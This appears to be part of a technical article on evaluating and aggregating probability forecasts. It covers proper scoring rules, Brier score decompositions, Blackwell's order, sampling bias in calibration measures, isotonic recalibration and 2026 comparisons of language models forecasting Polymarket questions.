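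The two criteria can disagree much more when the forecasters know almost nothing. Suppose the base rate is 0.9 and two forecasters know nothing else, so both forecast 0.9. The log-odds rule with a multiplier of 0.585 returns 0.93. Its regret is only 0.0008, but this loss is not a finite share of the possible improvement, because no improvement on the base rate was possible. A rule that does not know the base rate must therefore leave unanimous forecasts unchanged to have any guarantee on the ratio. Under the regret criterion, such a rule can extremize them a little, which helps when the forecasters have separate evidence.

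Guo and colleagues compared criteria by computing the best aggregator under each one, for two forecasters whose signals are independent given the outcome. The aggregator chosen for low regret performed better across a wide range of joint distributions than those chosen for low error or a low ratio, which they attribute to the other two criteria depending on only a few distributions. They conclude that a ratio is a poor criterion for aggregation, and cite Neyman and Roughgarden as having used one. However, the ratio they tested divides the aggregator's error by the oracular error, so it can be very large when the oracular aggregate is nearly perfect. Neyman and Roughgarden's ratio is then close to 1 if the aggregator's error is small, so the experiment does not show how their criterion would have performed.

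## Where squared error and other scoring rules disagree

The variance of a calibrated forecast measures how much the forecaster knows, but only in terms of squared error, which is one of infinitely many strictly proper scores. These scores can disagree about which of two forecasters knows more, even when both are calibrated.

### Two calibrated forecasters in either order

Suppose two calibrated forecasters predict events that happen half the time. Forecaster A says 0 or 1 on 60% of questions, is always right on those, and says 0.5 on the rest. Forecaster B says 0.1 or 0.9 every time.

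The best-known alternative to squared error is the logarithmic score. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.5 therefore always receives a penalty of 1 bit, while a forecast of 0.9 receives 0.15 bits if the event happens and 3.32 bits if it does not.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the forecasts | 0.15 | 0.16 |
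| Expected squared error | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Expected logarithmic score | 0.40 bits | 0.47 bits |

B is better by squared error and A is better by the logarithmic score. The scores differ in how much a forecaster gains by going from 0.9 to certainty. Someone who always says 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 and a logarithmic penalty of 1 bit. B's calibrated forecasts of 0.9 remove 64% of the squared error but only 53% of the logarithmic penalty. A removes the whole penalty on 60% of questions and none on the rest, so its reduction is 60% under either score, which is less than B's for squared error and more than B's for the logarithmic score. B would win under both scores if A were certain on half of the questions, and A would win under both if it were certain on 70% of them.

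### Scores as collections of bets

The difference is easier to interpret in terms of decisions. Suppose a ticket costs t and pays 1 if the event happens. Someone who trusts the forecast X buys the ticket when X is above t. If X is calibrated, their average gain is E[max(X − t, 0)].

| Price of the ticket | Average gain using A | Average gain using B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
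| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0 |

B is more useful at prices between 0.25 and 0.75, where the decision depends mainly on which outcome is more likely. A is more useful outside that range. At a price of 0.9, for example, B's forecasts never justify buying, while A's sometimes show that the ticket will pay.

Squared error gives every price equal weight. This follows from the identity

x² = 2∫₀¹ max(x − t, 0) dt,

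which makes E[X²] twice the average gain over all prices from 0 to 1. That average is 0.200 for A and 0.205 for B. Calibrated forecasts of the same event have the same mean, so ranking them by variance is the same as ranking them by this average gain.

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that other proper scores for events correspond to other weightings of the prices. The logarithmic score weights a price t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a price of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as a price of 0.5. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(x² + (1 − x)²). It weights a price of 0.5 about 2.8 times as heavily as prices near 0 or 1, and B's lead over A is larger under it than under squared error. The beta scores that Turtel and colleagues used to train two of their language models let the user choose which range of prices counts most.

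### When all proper scores agree

Every proper score ranks one calibrated forecaster at least as high as another exactly when the first is at least as useful at every price. Equivalently, the first forecaster's distribution of forecasts is a mean-preserving spread of the second's, which means that we can get it by splitting each of the second's forecasts into values that average to the original. For example, a forecaster who says 0.7 or 0.3 equally often can be turned into B by splitting both values. The 0.7 becomes 0.9 three quarters of the time and 0.1 one quarter of the time, and the 0.3 becomes 0.1 three quarters of the time and 0.9 one quarter of the time.

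Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg introduced this comparison of forecasters in the early 1980s. It is a case of Blackwell's order, which the statistician David Blackwell had used to compare experiments thirty years earlier.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* explains the order in terms of imitation. One forecaster is "sufficient" for another if adding randomness to the first's forecasts can produce forecasts with the same statistical relation to the outcome as the second's. For example, B can imitate a forecaster who says 0.7 or 0.3. In place of 0.9, B says 0.7 with probability ¾ and 0.3 with probability ¼, and in place of 0.1, B reverses these probabilities. The event then happens on 70% of the occasions when B says 0.7. The imitation has the same expected score as the imitated forecaster under any rule, and the expected score of B's own forecasts is at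 least as good under any proper rule.

B can do this without having seen any of the other forecaster's evidence. So a forecaster who ranks higher in Blackwell's order, like one whose forecasts have a higher variance, does not necessarily know everything the other forecaster knows.

Blackwell's order does not rank A and B, because neither can imitate the other. A cannot imitate B because A can be right at most 80% of the time, by guessing whenever its honest forecast would be 0.5, while 90% of B's forecasts are on the right side of 0.5. B cannot imitate A because B is never certain.

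Whenever Blackwell's order ranks two forecasters, variance ranks them the same way, because squaring is convex and splitting a value into others with the same average raises the average square. But variance is a single number, so it also ranks pairs like A and B, which Blackwell's order does not. In these pairs, the forecaster with the higher variance is more useful on average across equally weighted prices, but some users would do better with the other one.

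Scoring rules do not conflict in this way when one calibrated forecaster has all of another's information. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) compares ideal forecasts, which make full use of the information they are based on, as that information grows. The forecast based on the larger information set has the better expected score under every strictly proper rule, unless the two forecasts are always the same.

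The best aggregate uses all the reported forecasts, so it ranks first under every proper score. The choice of score can change only the ranking of the averages, medians and extremized averages that people use in its place.

### The decomposition for other scores

Every proper score splits into calibration and information content in its own way. Let s(x, m) be the expected score, where lower is better, for stating x when the event has probability m. The entropy e(m) = s(m, m) is the expected score for stating the true probability m. The divergence d(x, m) = s(x, m) − e(m) is the increase in expected score from stating x instead, which is never negative for a proper score.

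As before, let M be the recalibrated version of the forecast X. Averaging over the forecasts gives

expected score = E[e(M)] + E[d(X, M)].

Now let b be the base rate. An expected score is linear in the event's probability, so the average of s(b, M) is e(b), and therefore E[e(M)] = e(b) − E[d(b, M)]. Substituting this gives

expected score = e(b) − E[d(b, M)] + E[d(X, M)].

The expected value of a proper score can be split into terms for the uncertainty of the outcome, the information content and the calibration error. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* proves this for outcomes with any finite number of categories, and credits DeGroot and Fienberg with a similar split for events.

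For squared error, d(x, m) is (x − m)² and the information content is the variance of M. For the logarithmic score, the entropy is Shannon's and the information content is the mutual information between forecast and outcome. This is the average number of bits of uncertainty about the outcome that seeing the forecast removes. More generally, if φ is the convex function −e, the information content is E[φ(M)] − φ(E[M]). *On the Structure of Information* (2024) calls this Bregman information, or the Jensen gap.

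The forecaster who overreacts to the barometer in the rainy town shows how the balance between the parts can shift:

| Term | Squared error | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the outcome | 0.21 | 0.881 |
| Information content | 0.03 | 0.097 |
| Calibration error | 0.03 | 0.160 |
| Expected score | 0.21 | 0.944 |

Under squared error, the penalty for overreacting exactly equals the benefit of using the barometer, so this forecaster scores the same as the colleague who always says 0.3. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is about 1.65 times the benefit, so the colleague scores better.

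The variance identity generalizes beyond squared error. Tsyplakov (2013), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, shows that a calibrated forecast's expected score depends only on how definite the forecasts are. In the notation above, this expected score is the average of e(X). One can therefore rank calibrated aggregators in advance under any proper score, but A and B show that the ranking may depend on the score.

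### Forecasts of quantities

For a quantity such as inflation, the counterparts of proper scores are the Bregman losses. Given a strictly convex function φ, the loss from forecasting x when the outcome is y is

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

For any such φ, a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by stating the conditional expectation. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. For positive quantities, φ(x) = −ln x gives y/x − ln(y/x) − 1, which economists call QLIKE and often use to score volatility forecasts. QLIKE depends on the ratio of outcome to forecast, not on their difference.

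Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 1, 3, 10 or 14. Forecaster C can't tell 1 from 3 and says 2 for either, while forecaster D can't tell 10 from 14 and says 12 for either. Each otherwise knows the answer, and both are calibrated. C's expected squared error is 0.5 and D's is 2, so C is better under squared error. D is better under QLIKE, with an expected loss of 0.007 compared with C's 0.072, because QLIKE depends on proportional error, and missing by 1 is a large proportional error when the outcome is 1 or 3.

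*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reports Leonard Savage's result that squared error is, up to a constant multiple, the only Bregman loss that depends just on the difference between forecast and outcome. It is also the only one that stays the same if forecast and outcome trade places. Squared error is therefore the only Bregman loss that suits someone who wants forecasters to state their expectation and thinks a miss of one percentage point is equally bad at any level of inflation.

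### Miscalibrated forecasts and Patton's result

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that all Bregman losses rank forecasters the same way if the forecasters all use correctly specified models without estimation error and their information is nested, so that of any two forecasters, one knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking generally depends on the loss.

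Practical aggregators rarely meet the conditions. A simple average of differing calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated, and fitted weights contain estimation error. The median and the average of the same forecasts can also each retain information that the other loses.

In the two-signal example, the ranking of two aggregators reverses depending on the scoring rule. The simple average returns 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 when the correct probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A version that extremizes the average too much returns 0.99, 0.5 or 0.01.

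| Aggregate | Expected squared error | Expected logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.190 | 0.818 |
| Over-extremized average | 0.174 | 0.839 |
| Best aggregate | 0.170 | 0.735 |

The three aggregates contain the same information, so the reversal between the first two comes entirely from calibration error. In squared error, 0.99 is much closer to 0.9 than 0.7 is. But the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of 0.99 heavily enough in the one case in ten where it turns out wrong to outweigh this advantage. If the extremizing went all the way to 1 and 0, the squared error would still be only 0.175, but the expected logarithmic score would be infinite.

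Even so, scoring rules don't always rank miscalibrated forecasts differently. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) derives conditions under which one forecast beats another for every loss of this kind, and finds that this can happen even when both are highly imperfect. For instance, if an event happens 70% of the time when one forecaster says 0.8 and another says 0.9, 0.8 scores better on average under every strictly proper scoring rule, because both forecasts are too high and 0.9 is further off. Scoring rules can disagree when the forecasts err in opposite directions, as 0.7 and 0.99 do in the last example.

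*Robust Forecast Comparison* (2016) gives methods for testing whether one forecast is better than another under every loss in a class, such as all convex functions of the forecast error. But such a test may not rank the forecasts, even when someone has to choose between them. Patton instead recommends that people who run surveys or use forecasts specify the loss in advance.

### Which guarantees survive a change of score

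In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that their earlier calibration results, which they proved for squared error, also hold for any bounded proper score. The calibration error under such a score is at most a constant times the square root of the ordinary calibration error, so a procedure that drives the ordinary error to zero also drives the other to zero. The result does not cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

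Calibeating means matching another forecaster's score after removing that forecaster's calibration error. Achieving this under squared error does not necessarily carry over to other scoring rules. Foster and Hart give an example with ten questions, on five of which the event happens. The reference forecaster says 0.2 five times and 0.8 five times. The challenger says 0.5 six times, 1 twice and 0 twice. Both are perfectly calibrated on the ten questions.

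| | Reference forecaster | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Spherical score | 0.1754 | 0.1757 |

The challenger beats the reference forecaster by squared error but narrowly loses by the spherical score. (The logarithmic score puts the challenger well ahead, at 0.60 bits against 0.72.)

The challenger left useful information unused. On the six questions where the challenger's forecast was 0.5, the event happened every time the reference forecast was 0.8 and never when it was 0.2. The pair of forecasts determines the outcome on all ten questions, so an aggregator that used these patterns would have no error under any scoring rule.

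Foster and Hart therefore propose a stronger requirement, complete calibeating, under which the new forecasts must be calibrated within every combination of reference forecast and new forecast. When the new forecaster says 0.5, the event must happen half the time, whatever the reference forecaster said. The reference forecasts then add no information to the new ones, which guarantees that the new forecasts do at least as well as the reference forecasts under every bounded proper score. A forecaster can achieve this in the long run by running a separate calibration procedure for each reference forecast value, although this spreads the data over many more groups.

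The simpler method of forecasting the event's past frequency keeps its guarantee only if small changes in the forecast have small effects on the score. Suppose it is dry on odd-numbered days and rains on even-numbered days, and the reference forecaster gives the same forecast every day. The running frequency, starting at 0.5, is exactly 0.5 before each dry day and below 0.5 before each rainy day. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 will make the wrong choice every day. With a constant forecast, they would be wrong only half the time. The running frequency approaches 0.5, so its squared error is nearly the same as that of a constant 0.5, but the umbrella decision still depends on whether the forecast is exactly 0.5 or slightly below it.

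### The case for squared error

The main practical advantage of squared error for probabilities is that it is bounded. The error on any question is at most 1, so one very bad forecast cannot decide a comparison over hundreds of questions. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns probability 0 to even one event that happens has an infinite average loss, however good the other forecasts were.

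Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example using data on German loan applicants. They recalibrated several models on one part of the data and scored them on another. These included a logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), and the average of those two forecasts.

| Forecast | Squared error before | Squared error after | Logarithmic score before | Logarithmic score after |
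|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Random forest | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Recalibration hardly changed the squared errors, but it raised the average's logarithmic score by almost half. After recalibration, the random forest was best by squared error and the logistic regression was best by the logarithmic score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that a flexible recalibration curve can introduce step-like distortions. A few forecasts pushed too close to 0 or 1 could account for much of the increase in the logarithmic score.

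Squared error is also much easier to work with because it gives simple formulas for averaging and extremizing. In the two-signal example, each forecaster has an information content of 0.04 under squared error, and the two together have 0.08. Under the logarithmic score, each has 0.119 bits and together they have 0.266, which is more than the sum, so the pair's information content can no longer be found by adding.

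### The case against it

Squared error penalizes confident mistakes about rare events very lightly. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and a forecaster puts it at 0.01%. Understating the risk by a factor of 100 adds only 0.000098 to the expected squared error, about 1% of a correct forecaster's expected squared error. It adds 0.052 bits to the expected logarithmic score, 65% of a correct forecaster's expected logarithmic score.

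The mistake may be expensive for the town. If temporary barriers cost 1 million a year and would prevent a loss of 500 million, they are worth buying whenever the risk exceeds 0.2%. A town that believed the forecast would not buy them and would lose an extra 4 million a year on average.

*Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) makes a similar criticism, that someone who minimizes squared error may reasonably assign zero probability to very rare events. It examines 33,134 Australian weather forecasts. The national weather service confirmed that it usually evaluates its forecasts internally by squared error and by a yes-or-no loss with a threshold of 0.35, neither of which penalizes false certainty heavily. Revising the forecasts to avoid extreme errors made their logarithmic score finite and had little effect on the other two measures.

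A small calibration error under the logarithmic score guarantees a small one under squared error, but not the reverse. By Pinsker's inequality, the calibration error under squared error is at most half the calibration error under the logarithmic score, when the latter is measured with natural logarithms.

Foster and Hart show that a score is proper if and only if it is the loss of some decision maker who acts on the forecasts. The town could rank aggregators by how much money it would lose by following each one. This would measure exactly what the town cares about, but it would treat forecasts of 1% and 50% as equally good, since both lead the town to buy the barriers. A neighbouring town with more expensive barriers would need a different ranking. Squared error is a reasonable compromise when many users with different thresholds will rely on the same forecasts and few of those thresholds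 are close to 0 or 1.

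## Measuring the two parts on a finite set of questions

Most of the comparisons so far have used known probabilities. Someone choosing between real aggregators has a few hundred resolved questions at best, so they can only estimate the expected squared errors. The difference between two total scores is fairly easy to estimate, but splitting that difference into calibration error and information content is harder because the usual estimates of both parts are biased.

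### Comparing total scores on the same questions

The best way to compare two aggregators is to score both on the same questions, subtract one squared error from the other on each question, and average the differences. In the two-signal example, the simple average and Forecaster 1 give the same forecast on half of the questions, so the difference is zero. On the other half, Forecaster 1 forecasts 0.7 or 0.3, the average is 0.5, and the event has a 50% chance of happening. The average's squared error is lower by 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 when Forecaster 1 leans the wrong way and higher by 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 when Forecaster 1 leans the right way.

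The average's mean lead is therefore 0.25 × 0.24 − 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.02 per question, and the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.143. The standard error of the mean difference over n independent questions is 0.143/√n. The lead reaches two standard errors when n is about 204, and two standard errors is a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

Even with 204 questions, the measured lead has only about an even chance of passing that threshold, because it falls below its true value as often as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 400 questions. With 50 questions, the average would trail Forecaster 1 about one time in six.

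If the two aggregators had answered separate sets of questions, the variances of their squared errors would add, and each would need 444 questions to reach the same threshold. Using the same questions for both helps because a surprising outcome increases both squared errors, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) uses paired differences to compare six language models on resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. On about 1,500 of these questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183, with a 95% interval from 0.173 to 0.193. Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, with an interval from 0.181 to 0.203. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the paired difference, 0.001 to 0.017, excludes zero.

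Li and colleagues computed the intervals with a bootstrap. For a paired difference, they drew questions at random from the record, with replacement, until the new set was as large as the original, and computed the mean difference on the new set. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

They also report that the squared errors of their four Claude models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.75 on these later questions. If two models' squared errors have equal variances and that correlation, scoring both models on the same questions instead of separate sets cuts the variance of the difference between their mean squared errors to a quarter, as much as using four times as many questions would.

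### How many questions a comparison needs

The number of questions needed to detect a lead depends on more than its size. In the two-signal example, the simple average leads Forecaster 1 by 0.02 and trails the best aggregate by the same amount, but the gap between the average and the best aggregate takes only 76 questions to reach two standard errors. Luck matters less in that comparison because the two forecasts differ only when the event has a 90% or 10% chance.

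Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposed benchmark for forecasting systems, give a formula for the role of luck. Let two forecasts of the same event be x and a, and let q be its probability. The difference in squared error is

(Y − x)² − (Y − a)² = x² − a² − 2Y(x − a).

Only Y is random here, so the variance of the difference is 4q(1 − q)(x − a)². It is zero when the two forecasts are identical and increases as they get further apart.

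They use the formula to plan how many questions would show that a system is more accurate than the market price. They assume that the system and the market always differ by 0.15, that the events have even odds, and that the questions are independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lead in a one-sided test at the 5% level, one needs:

| True lead in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
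| 0.005 | 5,567 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.05 | 56 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of questions needed if the distance between the forecasts stays at 0.15. But if the better forecast makes the best use of the information in both, the lead equals the average squared distance between them. A smaller lead then means the forecasts are closer together, which reduces the noise in the comparison. For events near even odds, detecting a lead of 0.01 in this case takes about 620 questions instead of 1,392.

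Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that a future version could score only the questions on which a system clearly disagrees with the market. This would noticeably reduce the work only if someone could identify those questions before asking every forecaster every question. In the two-signal example, the average's lead over Forecaster 1 has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on the questions where they differ. Reaching two standard errors takes 100 such questions, and finding them means collecting about 200 questions in all, compared with 204 without the restriction.

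### Correlated questions and missing forecasts

These figures assume independent questions. Ten questions about one election may all turn on the same polling error, so they provide less evidence than ten questions about unrelated events. If questions come in groups of m, and the paired differences within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean difference is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. With five questions per election and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the number of questions needed rises from 204 to 612.

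The usual remedy is to treat each group of related questions as one unit. For example, a bootstrap can draw whole elections instead of single questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend this kind of correction when several markets concern the same election. Someone still has to decide which questions belong together, and questions on inflation, interest rates and share prices may also be related.

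Missing forecasts can also distort the comparison. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Aggregator A answers all of them, with expected squared errors of 0.05 on the easy ones and 0.25 on the hard ones. Aggregator B answers only the easy ones, with an expected squared error of 0.06. B's overall error is 0.06 and A's is 0.15, although A is better on every question that both answer.

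Li and colleagues got usable probabilities from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for only 1,152 of about 1,500 questions, so they compared each pair of models on the questions that both had answered. They did not fill the gaps with 0.5 or the model's own average, because the failures were not random and any filler would have biased the comparison. Their method is fair for the shared questions, but it does not show which model would have done better on the rest.

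### Why a calibrated forecaster looks miscalibrated

Chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated forecaster a measured calibration error, as in the earlier ten-day example. If they say f on n questions, the event's frequency in that group has variance f(1 − f)/n, so the squared gap between f and that frequency in Murphy's formula averages this amount instead of zero.

The formula weights each group by its share of the N questions, n/N. This cancels the n, so

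expected measured calibration error = (1/N) × Σ fₖ(1 − fₖ),

where the sum runs over the different values the forecaster uses.

Suppose a forecaster uses the ten values 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. The sum of p(1 − p) over these values is 1.675, so with 123 questions a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected measured calibration error of about 0.014. The measured error has a standard deviation of about 0.007 across sets of 123 questions. In the earlier comparison of ways to combine superforecasters' predictions of 123 events, the measured calibration errors were between 0.020 and 0.026. If those figures came from ten groups, more than half of each could be sampling noise. The differences between the aggregates are more trustworthy than the errors themselves, because every aggregate was scored on the same outcomes and the bias partly cancels.

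Measured information content is usually too high for the same reason. Chance spreads the group frequencies further apart, and the formula counts this spread as an ability to tell events apart. If the calibrated forecaster uses the ten values equally often, the expected results are:

| Quantity | True value | Average measured value with 123 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the outcome | 0.2500 | 0.2480 |
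| Information content | 0.0825 | 0.0941 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0136 |
| Squared error | 0.1675 | 0.1675 |

Ferro and Fricker (2012) show in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that measured calibration error is too high on average and the measured variance of the outcome is too low, while measured information content can err in either direction. For example, measured information content is too low for a forecaster who always knows the outcome. The group frequencies are then exactly 0 and 1, with no sampling variation, so measured information content equals the measured variance of the outcome, which is slightly too low on average. The three biases cancel in the total, so the mean squared error is still an unbiased estimate.

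*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* points out that the measured parts make recalibration look more useful than it is. In the table, replacing each forecast with the observed frequency appears to lower the score from 0.1675 to 0.1539. On new questions, the same replacement would make these forecasts worse, because they were already calibrated.

### Choosing the groups

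Many aggregators almost never produce the same value twice. An average of thirty forecasts might be 0.6137 on one question and 0.6142 on another. If each aggregate forecast is its own group, the observed frequency in every group is 0 or 1. The measured calibration error then equals the entire Brier score, and the measured information content equals the entire variance of the outcome, whoever made the forecasts.

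Researchers sort forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened. The result can depend heavily on the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, show this with forecasts of rain on 86 days in Niamey, Niger. For one forecasting method, the plot of observed frequencies against forecasts changes drastically between nine, ten and eleven bins.

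Wide bins also hide differences between the forecasts inside them. Suppose one bin contains forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 in equal numbers, and the event happens 60% and 80% of the time respectively. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 0.7, so the three-part formula gives this bin a mean squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The actual mean squared error is (0.24 + 0.16)/2 = 0.20.

*Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) gives the two missing terms. The first adds the variance of the forecasts within the bins, and the second subtracts twice their covariance with the outcome within the bins. In the example, the variance and covariance are both 0.01, so the formula becomes 0.21 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.20. If the event had instead happened 70% of the time for both forecasts, the difference between them would have been noise, so the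 covariance would be zero and the squared error 0.22.

Stephenson and colleagues recommend including both terms in the information content, since relabelling the bins cannot remove them. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with a single bin the usual three terms add up to 0.25, the variance of the outcome. The two extra terms were still substantial with five bins. Including them made the information content depend much less on the number of bins.

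Some users receive only rounded forecasts. Stephenson and colleagues mention a seasonal forecasting system that issued its probabilities in seven categories. For someone who receives only a category's average, the three-term sum is the correct score, and the extra terms measure the accuracy lost to rounding.

### Subtracting the expected noise

One remedy for the sampling bias is to estimate it and subtract it. It takes three steps:

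1. In each group, compute p(1 − p)/(n − 1), where p is the observed frequency and n the number of forecasts. This estimates the variance of the frequency.
2. Average these values over the groups, weighted by the number of forecasts in each, and subtract the result from the measured calibration error.
3. Subtract the same amount from the measured information content. Then add ō(1 − ō)/(N − 1) to both the information content and the variance of the outcome, where ō is the overall frequency and N the total number of forecasts.

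In the earlier record of 20 days, the forecaster said 0.9 five times and 0.1 fifteen times, and it rained on three days in each group. The estimated variances are 0.24/4 = 0.06 and 0.16/14 = 0.011, and their weighted average is 0.024.

| Quantity | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the outcome | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| Information content | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Calibration error | 0.030 | 0.006 |
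| Squared error | 0.210 | 0.210 |

In this record the observed frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities, so the uncorrected figures are exactly right and the correction makes them worse. But over many records of five and fifteen days, the measured calibration error would average 0.05, while the corrected one would average the true 0.03. The correction removes the bias but not the random error in any one record, and it can even produce a negative calibration error.

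It also fails for a group with only one forecast, because a single outcome can't show how much the frequency would vary. This helps explain why no decomposition is free of bias, which Ferro and Fricker proved. The one they propose has smaller biases than the standard version.

### Letting the data choose the bins

Instead of choosing bins by hand, Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to find the non-decreasing recalibration curve that best fits the outcomes. The procedure sorts the questions by forecast and uses the outcomes as the initial recalibrated values. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no value is higher than the next.

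Here is an example with eight questions:

| Forecast | Outcome | Recalibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The outcomes first fall between the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, from 1 to 0, so both become their average, 0.5. The 1 at 0.3 is now higher than the value after it, and pooling all three gives 2/3. The next outcome, at 0.7, is 0, so it joins the group and the average falls to 0.5. The values don't fall again after that, and the procedure ends with three bins.

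The two parts are then differences between scores, as Siegert proposed. The original forecasts score 0.225, the recalibrated ones 0.125, and the base rate of 0.5 scores 0.25. The calibration error is 0.225 − 0.125 = 0.10 and the information content is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. The base rate's score plus the calibration error minus the information content always equals the original score, with no leftover terms for variation within bins. If the forecasts repeat and the observed frequencies never fall as the forecast rises, the results are the same as Murphy's.

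For the rain forecasts in Niamey, the method gives:

| Forecast | Information content | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of weather-model runs | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.266 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.232 |
| Forecast from past climate | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.234 |
| Logistic regression on weather data | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.206 |

Forecasting the base rate every day would have scored 0.244, better than the ensemble, which came from a leading European weather centre. But the ensemble contained more information than two of the forecasts that beat it. Recalibrating it would have lowered its score to 0.200 on these 86 days, though probably by less on new ones.

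The restriction to rising frequencies makes the estimates more stable, but it can hide information. For the forecaster whose form had the event coded the wrong way round, the event becomes less frequent as the forecast rises, so the best non-falling curve is flat. The method would give an information content of zero and a calibration error of 0.24, when the true figures are 0.08 and 0.32. Averages can have the same problem. In the example of the switches with a slight tilt, the event happens 8% of the time when the average is 0.49, 90% when it is 0.50, and 12% when it is 0.51. Even with unlimited data, isotonic regression would give an information content of only 0.059, when the true figure is 0.160.

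Isotonic regression does not remove the sampling bias either. Suppose someone forecasts 0.4 and 0.6 for two tosses of a fair coin. The measured information content is 0.25 if the outcomes are 0 and 1 in that order, which happens a quarter of the time, and zero otherwise. Its average is therefore 0.0625, even though the forecasts contain no information. The bias shrinks as the number of questions grows. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, isotonic regression estimated the true frequencies more accurately than every binning rule they tried, at every sample size. However, the true frequencies in those simulations rose with the forecast, as the method assumes.

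One can check whether a measured calibration error is more than noise by simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities, as if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated, and comparing the measured error with the errors in the simulations. Dimitriadis and colleagues use such simulations to draw a band around the diagonal of a reliability diagram. One can also fit the recalibration on half of the questions and score it on the other half. The measured benefit of recalibrating can then be negative, as it was for the average of two models' forecasts in Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's loan data.

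The isotonic approach also works for forecasts of quantities such as inflation or temperature, which *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) covers in detail.

### Expected calibration error is a different measure

Peng and colleagues used the average absolute gap for their pairs of language models, a measure called expected calibration error in machine learning. It is not part of the squared error, and it can rank forecasters differently. Suppose one forecaster is always 0.12 too high, and another is 0.5 too high on a fifth of questions and exactly right on the rest. The first has the larger expected calibration error (0.12 against 0.10), but the second has the larger mean squared calibration error (0.05 against 0.014) because squaring gives more weight to large errors.

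Sampling noise affects expected calibration error more severely than the squared version. For the perfectly calibrated forecaster with ten values and 123 questions, expected calibration error averages about 0.09. With ten times as many questions, it falls only to about 0.03, whereas the squared version falls from 0.014 to 0.0014.

### Evaluations of language models in 2026

Li and colleagues gave their models only the text of each question, with no search results or market prices. On the questions that resolved from June 30, 2025 onward, the scores were:

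| Model | Questions | Brier score | Base rate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,502 | 0.183 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,502 | 0.186 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,152 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,501 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,502 | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,502 | 0.234 | 0.216 |

All four Claude models beat the base rate by more than sampling error can easily explain. Li and colleagues tested five paired differences between models. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by a convincing 0.024 (interval 0.014 to 0.035). Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.6 by 0.009, but the interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence when it is one of five tests. The other three intervals included zero.

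They also report the parts of the score for a model labelled only "Opus", with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets:

| Quantity | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from June 30, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the outcome | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Information content | 0.048 (0.040–0.061) | 0.034 (0.027–0.045) |
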